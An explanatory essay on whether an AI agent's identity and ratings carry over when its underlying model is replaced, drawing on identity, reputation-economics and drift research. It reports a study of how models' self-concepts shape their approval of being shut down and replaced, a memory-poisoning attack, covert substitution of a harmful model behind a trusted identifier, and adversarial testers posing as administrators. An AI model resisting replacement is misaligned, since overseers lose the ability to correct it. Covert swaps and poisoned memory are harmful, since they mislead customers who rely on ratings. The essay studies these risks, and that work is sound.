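# Whether an AI agent's identity and reputation should survive a change of its underlying model

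## What a model swap changes and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a language model combined with the instructions, memory, tools and software that let it carry out tasks, such as booking travel or sending invoices. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, produces the agent's decisions and is called the underlying model. Some agents also have a public name and a record of ratings, like sellers on an online marketplace, and customers check the record before giving them work. Operators often replace the underlying model and keep everything else, including the name and ratings. Philosophers, computer scientists and the companies that build agents disagree about whether the result is still the same agent and whether trust earned with the old model should count for the new one.

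Suppose a small bookkeeping firm offers an invoicing agent on a marketplace. The agent reads a customer's delivery notes, drafts the invoice and sends it. Customers have rated 400 of its tasks and called 388 good, which gives it a score of 97%. The firm then replaces the underlying model, but the agent keeps its name, its stored notes about customers, its tools and its score. The question for a new customer is how much a score earned with the old model should count.

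The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and chooses its parts, here the bookkeeping firm. The model provider is the company that trains or serves the underlying model. The identifier is the name, address or registry number by which others recognise the agent, and ratings attach to it. The configuration is the full set of model, instructions, memory, tools and software in use at a given moment. A model swap replaces the underlying model while the identifier stays the same. A swap is a silent change if nobody tells the people who rely on the agent.

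### The notation, and where it is too clean

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as A = (M, Σ, P). M is the underlying model. Σ is the external state that the operator keeps outside the model: a persona description, memories of past work, and standing rules. P is the interaction protocol, which covers how the operator specifies the task and formats the prompt. A swap turns (M, Σ, P) into (M′, Σ, P).

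Language models vary from run to run, so an agent's behaviour would differ somewhat even without a swap. Kang and colleagues therefore call a change in behaviour drift only when it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one configuration. They also separate three claims that an operator might make after a swap: that the new model is good, that the external state makes it better, and that the agent behaves as it did before. The first two can be true while the third is false. For example, the firm's new model might beat the old one on every public test and benefit from the stored customer notes, yet still handle a disputed delivery in a way that no customer has ever rated. In their experiment, some but not all pairs of models showed drift.

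A new model often forces changes to an agent's tools and software, which have no obvious place in the triple. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* warned developers that the model does not accept custom values for temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and that it can call tools only through one of the company's two main interfaces. A firm that had built its invoicing agent on the other interface would have to rewrite part of the software to switch models. That swap is more accurately written as (M′, Σ, P′), and if invoices then go wrong, the model is only one possible cause.

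### Four ways the model can change

Sometimes an agent's model changes without the operator doing anything. OpenAI sells access to a model under the name chat-latest, which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it updated the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production work, but a model with a fixed name can also change in behavior. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had degraded how both models understood images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An invoicing agent using either model to read scanned delivery notes would have started reading them better overnight, with no change in the model's name.

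Providers offer ways to keep using the same model version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that behaviour stays consistent, though the only snapshot it lists is the model's undated name. Google Cloud's guide to moving applications to Gemini 2 described the opposite, an alias that switches to each new stable Gemini model as it comes out. The provider knows about all these changes, and the operator knows if it reads the provider's notices. The customer with task 401 has no reason to read them and would not know which model name to look for.

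A planned upgrade within one provider's range is much more visible to the operator. OpenAI emails customers who use a model it plans to retire and names a replacement. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, although its own schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice. The GPT-5 snapshot dated August 7, 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the recommended successor. Operators therefore often swap models because they have to. A firm that built its agent on GPT-5, for example, must replace the model by that date unless it can arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI suggests running representative requests against both models before switching, but no part of this process notifies the firm's own customers.

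The operator may also move the agent to a different provider. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes moving a working agent with stored memories from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Zhao and Zhao also replaced the harness, the software that passes requests to the model and runs its tools, in the same step. The agent's identity record, memory and 22 old task numbers survived intact. The customer, again, is unaware of such a change. The operator knows about it, but relies on the provider's service to report the model's name accurately. In a later trial, Zhao and Zhao moved tasks to another service, Muse, and could not tell which model was answering.

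Routing is harder to handle because there is no moment when the model changes. A service may send hard requests to a large model and easy ones to a smaller related model, so M is a set of models plus a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the invoicing agent had always worked this way, with the small model handling 100 of the 400 tasks and making all 12 mistakes. The small model's success rate would be 88% and the large one's 100%, so the published 97% would describe neither. If the firm then sent half of all tasks to the small model to save money, customers should expect about 94%, although neither model had changed. Only the router's operator could work this out, and they would need its logs to do so.

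### Four candidates for "the same agent"

Changing an agent's model raises the same kind of question as the ship of Theseus. The Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, until no original plank remained, and philosophers ask whether it was still his ship. The comparison only partly fits, because a new plank does the same job in the same way as the old one, and nobody can assume that of a new model. The model is also more central to the agent than any one plank is to the ship, because it makes the decisions that customers were rating.

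The simplest candidate is the responsible operator. On this view, the invoicing agent is the same agent for as long as the same firm runs it and takes responsibility for it, so the swap changes nothing and the full 97% carries over. People treat companies this way, since a company keeps its name as its staff change. But the view is too generous to the operator, because the firm could replace the model, the instructions and the tools, set the agent to giving tax advice, and still show 388 good ratings out of 400. It is also too strict when the agent is sold. If a competitor bought the agent intact, it would count as a new agent even though it would produce the next invoice just as before.

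People who build long-lived agents tend to locate an agent's identity in its memory. Letta, a company that makes software for such agents, takes the strongest position. In its *Context Constitution*, a document addressed to the agents, Letta tells them to form an identity "beyond that of the underlying model" and to keep it across many generations of models. Letta has since said, "The model is ephemeral. The agent is not." The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, rather than as a model or a piece of hardware.

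Zhao and Zhao ask of an agent with a new model, "did the agent migrate or die?" They answer that it migrated, provided its identity record, memory and "body" (its code, prompts, tools and policies) continue. They count models and harnesses as replaceable. All of these accounts seem to give the invoicing agent's operator the answer it wants, since the firm kept the stored notes and changed only the model.

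Defining an agent by its memory is a problem because anyone with access can copy that memory. Letta advertises this as a benefit, since developers can move an agent's memories to other agents and providers or branch them into several versions. But if memory makes the agent, a firm that copies the invoicing agent's files five times has five agents, each of which did the same 400 tasks. Zhao and Zhao add the condition that only one authorised successor may carry on as the original. That works, but it makes identity depend on the operator again, because somebody has to authorise the successor. Chalmers's version has a different odd result for ratings. If the invoicing agent opens a new thread for every job and nothing joins the threads, its 400 tasks belong to 400 entities with one rating each. Deletion is also a problem if memory makes the agent, because a firm that wiped the customer notes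 for privacy reasons would end the agent without touching the model.

Letta's *Context Constitution* also qualifies the company's slogan. It acknowledges a "fundamental tension" between the agent's identity and the personality that training has built into the model, and allows that an agent may partly take on the character of whichever model it runs on. When Letta tested this, different models given the same kinds of memory and history behaved quite differently. In one scenario, a user argued that the agent should ignore its records of their past work and rely on general knowledge. Anthropic's Opus defended the records, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the user's claim at once and agreed to stop consulting them. An invoicing agent that drops its customer notes when a customer objects to them does its job less well, whatever the notes contain. Letta has reason to think memory is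 enough to determine how an agent will act, so its results are fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

A third candidate is the persona, which consists of the name, the role and the recognisable manner. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that the persistent character people meet in a chatbot is an illusion, since several models in several data centres may handle successive turns and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character arises in the exchange between user and model. They consider it real if crediting it with beliefs and wants predicts the conversation better than any lower-level description would, so it can last even when several models take turns producing it.

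That defence covers a single conversation, not work spanning 400 invoices. It also makes continuity depend on whether the beliefs and habits that customers credited to the agent still predict what it does. If they stop predicting its behaviour under the new model, then by Keeling and Street's test the old pattern has gone, and the persona file cannot restore it.

A persona can also fail without a model swap. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a persistent agent that came back from idle periods describing itself as Claude, an AI assistant, instead of as the character its operator had installed. The evidence comes from one model family and one deployment, but it is enough to show an odd consequence of the persona view, that the invoicing agent could stop existing over an idle weekend and perhaps exist again later. Copying is a problem for this view too, since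 a rival could paste the persona text into its own system. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to imitate a described role from an identity that people can still attribute to one particular agent after authorised changes. A marketplace needs the second, though neither has much to do with whether the totals on an invoice are right.

The last of the four views identifies the agent with its model weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. On this view, the firm replaced its invoicing agent overnight with a new one that had no ratings. The view focuses on the part that made the agent's decisions, but it has the strangest results of the four. Every agent running on the same model would be one agent, so the invoicing agent would be the same agent as a competitor's and a recipe chatbot. An agent built on that GPT-5 snapshot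 would last about sixteen months, until a date the provider chose. An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. OpenAI described its September fix as a repair to image encoding, which need not have involved the weights of either model.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) goes further, arguing that an agent cannot ground a reputation in the first place because its modules are replaceable.

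### Why asking the agent does not help

Experiments by Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, suggest that if an operator asked an agent whether its identity survives a model swap, the answer would mostly reflect the agent's training. They trained separate copies of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to. One set of copies learned that they were their weights, another that they were the single running process (the "instance"), and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained only definitions, with no wishes or value judgments.

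Hao and Ho then described an identical second deployment and asked each model whether it considered that deployment to be itself. The original models answered yes in fewer than 1% of responses. The figure was 70% for copies trained to identify with their weights, 83% for those trained to identify with their preferences, and 0% for those trained to identify with the running process.

In another scenario, closer to a swap, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one from a different model series.

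| What the model had learned "I" refers to | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 11% | 5% |

Hao and Ho also trained a version that identified with its weights, tools, access and memory together, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "agent". It accepted an identical substitute in 75 to 100% of responses, depending on the base model. It accepted an unrelated substitute in at most 9% of responses on all but one base model, where the rate was 50%.

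These answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations come from a single training run per variant and do not show what a deployed agent would do. The averages in the top row also hide wide disagreement between models. One untrained model approved the identical substitute every time, while another did so in 16% of its decisions. Still, those 1,200 short dialogues were enough to move a model from one theory of its own identity to another.

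Letta's tests found the same weakness in conversation. In one, an automated tester posing as an administrator told the agent that it had just moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, asked whether it felt "like a new entity now", and pressed it to start afresh. Continuity across models was among the principles that agents abandoned most often. Instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before every exchange, helped them resist. Letta treats the lapses as faults to repair, which makes sense for its product. But a customer learns nothing from hearing "I am the same agent" if a paragraph of instructions can produce that answer.

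### Three questions inside "the same agent"

The four candidates keep giving odd results partly because people who ask whether it is the same agent want to know different things. Engineers have begun to divide the notion of identity for practical reasons. In *Should persistent identity be treated as a first-class architectural component*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, rowanseerwald separates an internal identity (the versioned prompts, tools and model) from an external one (the identifier and the party behind it). The poster is promoting an identity registry and so has an interest in the external identity, but the split is sensible. It needs one further division to fit the invoicing agent.

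Suppose task 401 goes badly and the customer pays a wrong invoice. The customer will first want to know who is answerable. That depends on the operator, which is still the same firm after it changes its model.

The 400 ratings are for tasks done under this identifier, and a model swap cannot change that history. An agent that now uses the identifier may claim the ratings only if it descends from the agent that did the work and is not a copy. Memory helps establish this, as does Zhao and Zhao's rule about a single authorised successor.

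The model matters a great deal when predicting how the agent will do on task 401. Customers rated the output of (M, Σ, P), but (M′, Σ, P) will do the next job. The 388 good ratings are evidence about the new configuration only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, which somebody has to measure. The marketplace page still shows 97% the next morning. That figure is correct as a record of past work, but the customer will almost certainly read it as a forecast.

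## How reputation works and whether an agent with replaceable parts can hold one

A rating record like the invoicing agent's helps customers predict how the next task will go. It also gives the operator a reason to behave well, since bad ratings drive customers away. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, connect the first function to the seller's skill and the second to the seller's effort. Buyers can see neither, but they learn about skill from past results and can influence effort by taking their business elsewhere. Diners at a restaurant, for example, gradually find out how talented the chef is, and the prospect of empty tables discourages the chef from buying cheap ingredients.

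A model swap can make an agent's reputation score a poor predictor of its behavior without weakening the score as a deterrent. The old score predicts how the agent will behave only to the extent that the new configuration behaves like the old one. But a bad score can still punish the bookkeeping firm, which chose both models and decided how much to test the new one and whether to tell anyone about the change. If the new model sends out wrong invoices, the firm loses business just as it would have before the swap.

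### From ratings to a forecast

The percentage of good ratings, like the marketplace's 97%, works badly for short records, because an agent whose only rating is good scores 100%. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a score that handles short records better.

Suppose every task has the same unknown probability θ of going well. Before any ratings arrive, Jøsang and Ismail treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, Bayes' rule weights each value in proportion to θ^r (1 − θ)^s. Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its mean is the forecast for the next task (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

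expected θ = ∫ θ^(r+1) (1 − θ)^s dθ ÷ ∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^s dθ = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

This amounts to giving every agent one good and one bad rating before it starts. A newcomer scores 1/2, and an agent with ten good ratings out of ten scores 11/12, or about 0.917. The invoicing agent, with 388 good outcomes and 12 bad ones, scores 389/402, or about 0.968. With 400 ratings, the correction barely changes the score, and the standard deviation of the estimate is under one percentage point.

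That precision depends on θ staying the same for every task. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) calls this kind of trust model static because it assumes that one fixed probability distribution describes an agent's behaviour. If the firm swaps the agent's underlying model after task 400, the formula still adds new ratings to old ones as if they all described the same model.

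Because agents change, Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, to the beta system. They multiplied the existing counts by λ whenever a new rating arrived, so a rating that is n tasks old counts for λ^n of a fresh one. Setting λ to 1 keeps every rating at full weight, and setting it to 0 keeps only the latest. Hu and colleagues describe the beta system as assuming that behaviour doesn't change, which is accurate for the basic formula but overlooks the forgetting factor.

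Suppose the firm's new model gets only 80% of invoices right, and the old model's 12 failures came at regular intervals. The agent's expected score would then change as follows.

| Forgetting factor | Day of the swap | After 20 more tasks | After 50 more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.949 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.767 | 0.751 |

If old ratings never lose weight, the score still rounds to 95% after about ten wrong invoices. A bad rating also lowers the score less when an agent has a long record. One bad rating takes about 0.2 percentage points off the invoicing agent's score, while an agent with only ten ratings, all good, would lose 7 points.

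A factor of 0.9 lets the score change quickly but discards most of the evidence. However long the record, the old ratings together never weigh more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, new ones. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put this limit at about eight, but their formula gives ten.) An agent that has been right 97% of the time for 400 tasks therefore scores only 0.892. ElSalamouny and colleagues found nothing in the literature to guide the choice of factor, and they note that discounting the past is a mistake if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

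No forgetting factor helps the customer with task 401, because forgetting works only after someone has received wrong invoices. It also ignores the date of the swap, which the operator often knows exactly. ElSalamouny and colleagues favour a hidden Markov model, in which an agent moves among several unseen states, each with its own success rate. This would suit an agent whose router switches between two models. It would help much less with an agent on a new model, because the record contains no earlier results from that state.

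### When a bad name costs nothing to drop

Punishment works only if the operator loses something when its ratings fall. If the bookkeeping firm can register the same agent under a new name for free, it can escape a bad score by abandoning the old name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free names affect cooperation among strangers.

In their model, many players are paired at random each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see each identifier's record. If identifiers are permanent, players can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. If new identifiers are free, a cheater can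 return in the next round looking like a newcomer, so this strategy no longer deters cheating.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers tolerate being cheated some of the time by established players. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again, which discourages cheaters from starting over, but honest newcomers lose out too. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does noticeably better than an average payoff of 1 − α/(2 − α) per round, where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this limit is about 0.95 when identifiers can be freely replaced, while permanent identifiers allow a payoff close to 1.

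Friedman and Resnick observed that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices and new buyers may have to wait longer for their goods. The beta score also puts newcomers at a disadvantage by starting them at one half, but a fast agent can overcome this in an afternoon, since twenty-nine good ratings in a row are enough to match the invoicing agent's 0.968. Hu and colleagues use the term "speed washing" for building a record from many small tasks and then exploiting it on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail's system can partly defend against this by giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions.

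Friedman and Resnick also considered ways to make new names harder to get. An entry fee would work, but a fee high enough to deter rich players would shut out poor ones. They preferred an intermediary that gives each person one permanent identifier per marketplace, with encryption to stop even the intermediary from learning who uses which. A marketplace could likewise give each operator one permanent identifier. Giving one to each agent would achieve little, because a firm can create as many agents as it likes.

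Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents whose controllers nobody can identify. They distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, and assume that agents with more of either attract more work. More work also means the agent handles more money. Honesty pays only if the future business at risk, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what the agent could take at once. A good reputation therefore raises both the temptation to cheat and the cost of being caught. Gatta and colleagues find that a deposit, which the agent forfeits for misconduct, can make honesty the more profitable choice, although it also makes honest work more expensive.

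In Friedman and Resnick's game, players change their names to escape their past conduct. An agent keeps its name when its underlying model is replaced, so a closer comparison is a firm that keeps its name under new owners.

### Firm names that outlive their owners

In 1990 the economist David Kreps published a theory of how customers can trust a firm when the people running it will soon be gone. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an online summary of his paper, presents it as a game. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer doesn't, there is no deal and both get nothing. If the buyer does and the seller honours that trust, each gets 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. A seller who plays only once does better by abusing trust, so the buyer stays away.

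In Kreps's solution, each seller buys a name for a price p on arrival and sells it for p on leaving, but the name becomes worthless if its owner abuses a customer's trust. A seller who honours trust earns −p + 1 + p = 1, while one who abuses it earns −p + 2, so honesty pays better if p is greater than 1. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, stresses that in this theory the firm bears the reputation, not the individuals. Customers can go on trusting the name as owners change because each owner has money invested in it.

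This is probably the best precedent for letting an agent's reputation survive a model swap, since the bookkeeping firm also has money tied up in a name. But the arrangement can collapse if customers come to believe the name is worthless, because its owner then has no reason to protect it and the belief comes true. Kreps also assumes that every owner can honour a customer's trust if they want to, whereas a new model may be unable to do the job even if its operator wants it to.

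Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, found that when owners differ in quality and customers cannot see a name change hands, an active market for names is certain to develop, and there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy the good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad owners have a strong interest in buying a reputation because, unlike good owners, they cannot build one from scratch. A silent change of model creates a similar incentive. A firm installing a cheap model that would never earn 97% gains much more from an inherited 97% than a firm whose new model would soon earn it anyway.

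Ratings still carry some information in this kind of market. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, Tadelis (2001) later modeled a market with hidden trades and found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. But customers have to suffer the failures before the name loses its value.

Hakenes and Peitz found that a reputation can survive a change of ownership even when customers see it. They considered the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can hardly miss the arrival of a new doctor. In their model, a good doctor outbids a bad one for a practice with many lucrative patients, because those patients will stay with a good doctor but leave a bad one after a single treatment. Patients of a good practice can therefore expect a good successor, so they stay. Real patients are warier, and a German guidebook that Hakenes and Peitz cite estimates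 that 30% of privately insured patients leave when a practice changes hands.

This reassurance does not extend to model swaps, because it relies on bidding to sort good successors from bad ones. The bookkeeping firm can buy a good model or a poor one at a list price that is the same whether its agent has 388 good ratings or none, so there is no bidding for the agent's name.

Disclosure can also do harm. *Tadelis (2001)* (2016), a summary of a related Tadelis paper on owners who choose how hard to work, reports that society can end up worse off if clients see names being traded. Owners near retirement keep working hard if they expect to sell a good name, and they may have less to sell if clients distrust names that have changed hands. Similarly, an operator planning to swap models next month could have less reason to look after its ratings this month if the swap would erase them.

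### The case against reputation for agents

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for an agent built on a language model. They draw eight conditions for reputation from biology, game theory and economics. The rated party must keep one identity over time, and a new identity must be hard to get. Its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour. It must deal with others repeatedly, and third parties must be able to find out what it did. Both it and the community must remember. Losing reputation must hurt, and onlookers must learn from seeing that happen. Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

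Agents, in their view, fail these conditions in four ways:

- **Replaceable parts.** An operator can change the model, prompts, tools or memory separately, so there is no fixed thing for the ratings to describe.
- **A fluid persona.** The agent's character comes from training and instructions, and a short change to a prompt can alter it.
- **Detachable memory.** The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a bad rating teaches it nothing, and other people control its stored memories. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries.
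- **Easy copying.** An operator can delete a disgraced agent and start an identical one in seconds.

To make the point about memory, Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson is lost when the context resets. Punishing a model through its context is therefore futile, but an agent's mistakes can still lead to lasting improvement. If the invoicing agent bills for goods that never arrived, the firm can add a standing rule to check every line against the delivery note. The customer then gets correct invoices, even though only the firm has learned the lesson.

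Hu and colleagues describe three ways to launder a reputation. In one, configuration-swap laundering, the operator replaces the model, prompt or tools and keeps the identifier and its ratings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a malicious version, in which someone registers a valid identifier, builds a high reputation and then secretly substitutes a harmful model. Hu and colleagues also count routine updates by model providers as configuration-swap laundering.

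In clean-slate laundering, the problem that Friedman and Resnick studied, the operator escapes bad ratings that an agent earned by abandoning that agent and starting a new one. A configuration swap instead keeps a good reputation that the current agent did not earn.

In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and runs it under another name. Customers then trust the copy because it behaves like the original. This seems a weaker threat to a marketplace that attaches ratings to identifiers, because a clone of the invoicing agent would start with no ratings and a score of one half. Customers would be right to expect the same results from an exact clone, so the danger comes from modifications they cannot see.

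Hu and colleagues call the outcome a credibility trap, in which people rely on a score that no longer tracks behaviour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes a much more favourable view of reputation. It treats a good record as a valuable asset that gives agents an economic reason to be reliable, and separates reputation, which is public, from trust, which is each customer's private threshold for a given task. Agents that have earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while highly reputed ones would work with minimal intervention. Unless such a scheme takes model swaps into account, the invoicing agent would get the least supervision just after its swap, when nobody has yet seen the new model work.

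*Intelligent AI Delegation* would also replace the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. That would stop the firm from using its invoicing record to sell tax advice. The credentials wouldn't help with a change of model unless each one also recorded which model had done the work.

### The objections and their answers

An obvious objection is that companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that people with bodies stand behind every company. Shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is true, but it weakens their case, because such people also stand behind the invoicing agent. If a company can rely on its owners' sensitivity to loss, it is hard to see why an agent run by a company could not do the same.

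The comparison with companies helps less with prediction. A company usually replaces its staff a few at a time, and the remaining staff train the new ones. Hakenes and Peitz note that reputation typically passes gradually in fields such as consulting and investment banking. A model swap is more like an accounting firm replacing all its accountants overnight and giving the new ones the old files. Customers would still hold the firm responsible, but few would assume the new accountants were as good as the old ones.

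The next objection is that customers can hold the operator accountable. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, where an identifiable operator can bear the consequences. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person who takes the blame may barely understand or control what happened. In extreme cases there is nobody to blame, as when another agent created the agent or its owner abandoned it without switching it off. They mention a proposal for companies run by AI but owned by humans, which would at least guarantee a responsible owner.

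Hu and colleagues say that the web is heading towards agents with no responsible person behind them. Their evidence includes blockchain agents that already control their own wallets. This shows that such agents can exist, but not that they will do much of the world's work. Diluted responsibility is a more immediate concern for the bookkeeping firm. If it used OpenAI's chat-latest, it would be blamed for OpenAI's changes to the model, although it would also have chosen that name knowing the model behind it could change.

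Others object that models are becoming safer and more stable. Hu and colleagues answer that better training can make an agent's persona more stable but cannot stop an operator from replacing its parts or copying it. They say good behaviour is a property of one configuration. This is their most convincing reply about model swaps, because two models can each be perfectly consistent and still handle a disputed delivery differently. Stability still makes the 400 ratings a better guide to the model that earned them. The same reply applies to models that keep learning while they work, which might remember their punishments but would also keep changing their behaviour.

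Still, this argument does not prove that two models must differ on any particular job. Hu and colleagues show that the operator *can* change everything behind the name, and they cite evidence that behaviour drifts. They also accept that reputation can work among AI agents under the right conditions. They attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of simulated agents, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers.

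### Agents with a known, solvent operator

The bookkeeping firm has a registered name and some money, and it wants to stay in business. Checking the eight conditions with this firm in mind gives a different result from checking them for the agent alone.

| Condition | The agent alone | The firm that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting identity | Fails, since any part can change | Holds while the firm exists |
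| A new identity is expensive | Fails | Holds if the marketplace verifies firms |
| The past predicts the future | Unknown after a swap | Holds for the firm's care, not for the new model's skill |
| Repeated dealings | Only if the configuration lasts | Holds while the firm wants more customers |
| Both sides remember | Memory is easy to edit or wipe | Holds, through staff and accounts |
| Others can observe conduct | Results are visible, the model is not | Results are visible, the swap may not be |
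| Losing reputation hurts | No good evidence that it does | Holds while the firm has something to lose |
| Onlookers learn from punishment | Fails | Holds, since rival firms notice lost business |

The firm meets most of the conditions that make punishment work, so the argument doesn't rule out using reputation to discipline known operators. It is a much stronger objection when nobody answers for the agent. Hu and colleagues also cite a theorem that a reputation system that treats all participants alike cannot be both informative and immune to fake identities. But that condition doesn't hold in a marketplace that checks company registrations.

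Solvency matters because reputation works through future income. A firm that expects to close next month has little future business to lose, so in Gatta and colleagues' comparison even a modest one-off gain can outweigh that loss. The firm might install the cheapest model available and rely on the old score for its last few weeks. If that model got 80% of invoices right, the beta score would stay above 95% for about 47 tasks, and the model would get about nine of them wrong.

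A solvent firm can still avoid punishment if it runs fifty agents under unrelated names, since it can let one name fail and move its customers to another. Ratings that appear only under the agent's name make this easier. Hu and colleagues warn that scores can shift blame from operators, whom regulators can reach, to a number for which nobody is responsible. A marketplace could reduce both problems by listing every agent under its verified operator and showing the operator's whole record.

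Knowing the operator helps much less with predicting how the agent will behave. The firm once chose a good model and kept its customers satisfied, which is some reason to expect it to choose carefully again. But it may have had little time to test the new model if its provider was retiring the old one. Even careful testing may miss a fault that appears only in unusual deliveries. Hu and colleagues would reset the score whenever the configuration changes. That would be too harsh if the two models produce the same invoices and about right if they have little in common, so the next question is how much a swap usually changes an agent's behaviour.

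## How much behaviour and memory survive a swap

A new model can be better or cheaper than the one it replaces and still behave differently. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Chen and colleagues traced part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less responsive to prompts for step-by-step reasoning. The service kept its name throughout, and a firm whose instructions relied on such reasoning could have lost accuracy without changing anything itself.

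Both models are obsolete, but experiments on newer ones have found the same kind of changes. These experiments have also begun to show how much an agent's stored memory can keep its behaviour consistent.

### Scores across releases of one model line

Model providers often publish scores on trust benchmarks, which test qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and the handling of harmful requests. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a score for one release still holds for the next. They tested three successive generations of four openly available model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks. They gave every model the same 200 questions from each benchmark, in three prompt formats.

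From one model generation to the next, scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. Scores on 200 questions would vary a little even if the models were equally good, so Fan and colleagues simulated how much change to expect by chance. For each model line, benchmark and prompt format, they pooled the correct answers from all three generations and simulated scores with every generation at the pooled accuracy. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, and that average exceeded 3.30 in only one simulation in a thousand.

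The average hides large differences between the lines. Calculated from the published scores, it is 3.7 points for Mistral alone and 11.3 for Qwen. On truthfulness, the three Mistral models were very stable, scoring 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%, while the Qwen models scored 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%.

Some of Qwen's fall may come from the test itself. The models had only 64 tokens (word fragments) for each reply, and one prompt format asked them to reason before answering. For that format, the test scored the last option letter in the reply, so a wordy model could run out of tokens before answering and be scored on a letter from its reasoning.

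Fan and colleagues conclude that a trust score applies only to the release on which it was measured, and that people relying on it should measure again after each materially new release. They limit this conclusion to open models of at most 12 billion parameters, excluding closed commercial models, and to their own versions of the benchmarks, four of which differ from the standard ones. They also tested the models without an agent's memory or tools. It would be a mistake to subtract eight points from the invoicing agent's 97%, because most scores in the audit lay between 40% and 75%, where there is more room to move in both directions.

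### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the bookkeeping firm keeps the paperwork for its 400 rated tasks and runs them all again on the new model. This time 392 come out right, up from 388, so accuracy rises from 97% to 98%. The new model may have fixed four of the 12 old failures and broken nothing. Or it may have fixed all 12 and failed on eight tasks that the old model got right. The average is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the number of tasks fixed and the number broken:

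new total − old total = tasks fixed − tasks broken

Researchers use the term "negative flips" for tasks that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These matter more to existing customers than average performance does, because a customer whose agent has always handled invoices correctly has probably stopped checking them.

Echterhoff and colleagues studied negative flips in *MUSCLE* (2024), using updates within families of open models such as Llama and Phi. In the worst combination of update and task, more than 60% of cases flipped. Summarising conversations produced many flips, partly because the researchers graded summaries on a continuous scale, which shows even a slight decline. They also found more flips when the new model was only a little better than the old one. A small overall gain can result from many fixes and almost as many breakages. To reduce flips, they trained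 a small add-on that keeps the new model closer to the old one's correct answers. This reduced the flips and kept most of the improvement, but only an operator that can train its model could use it.

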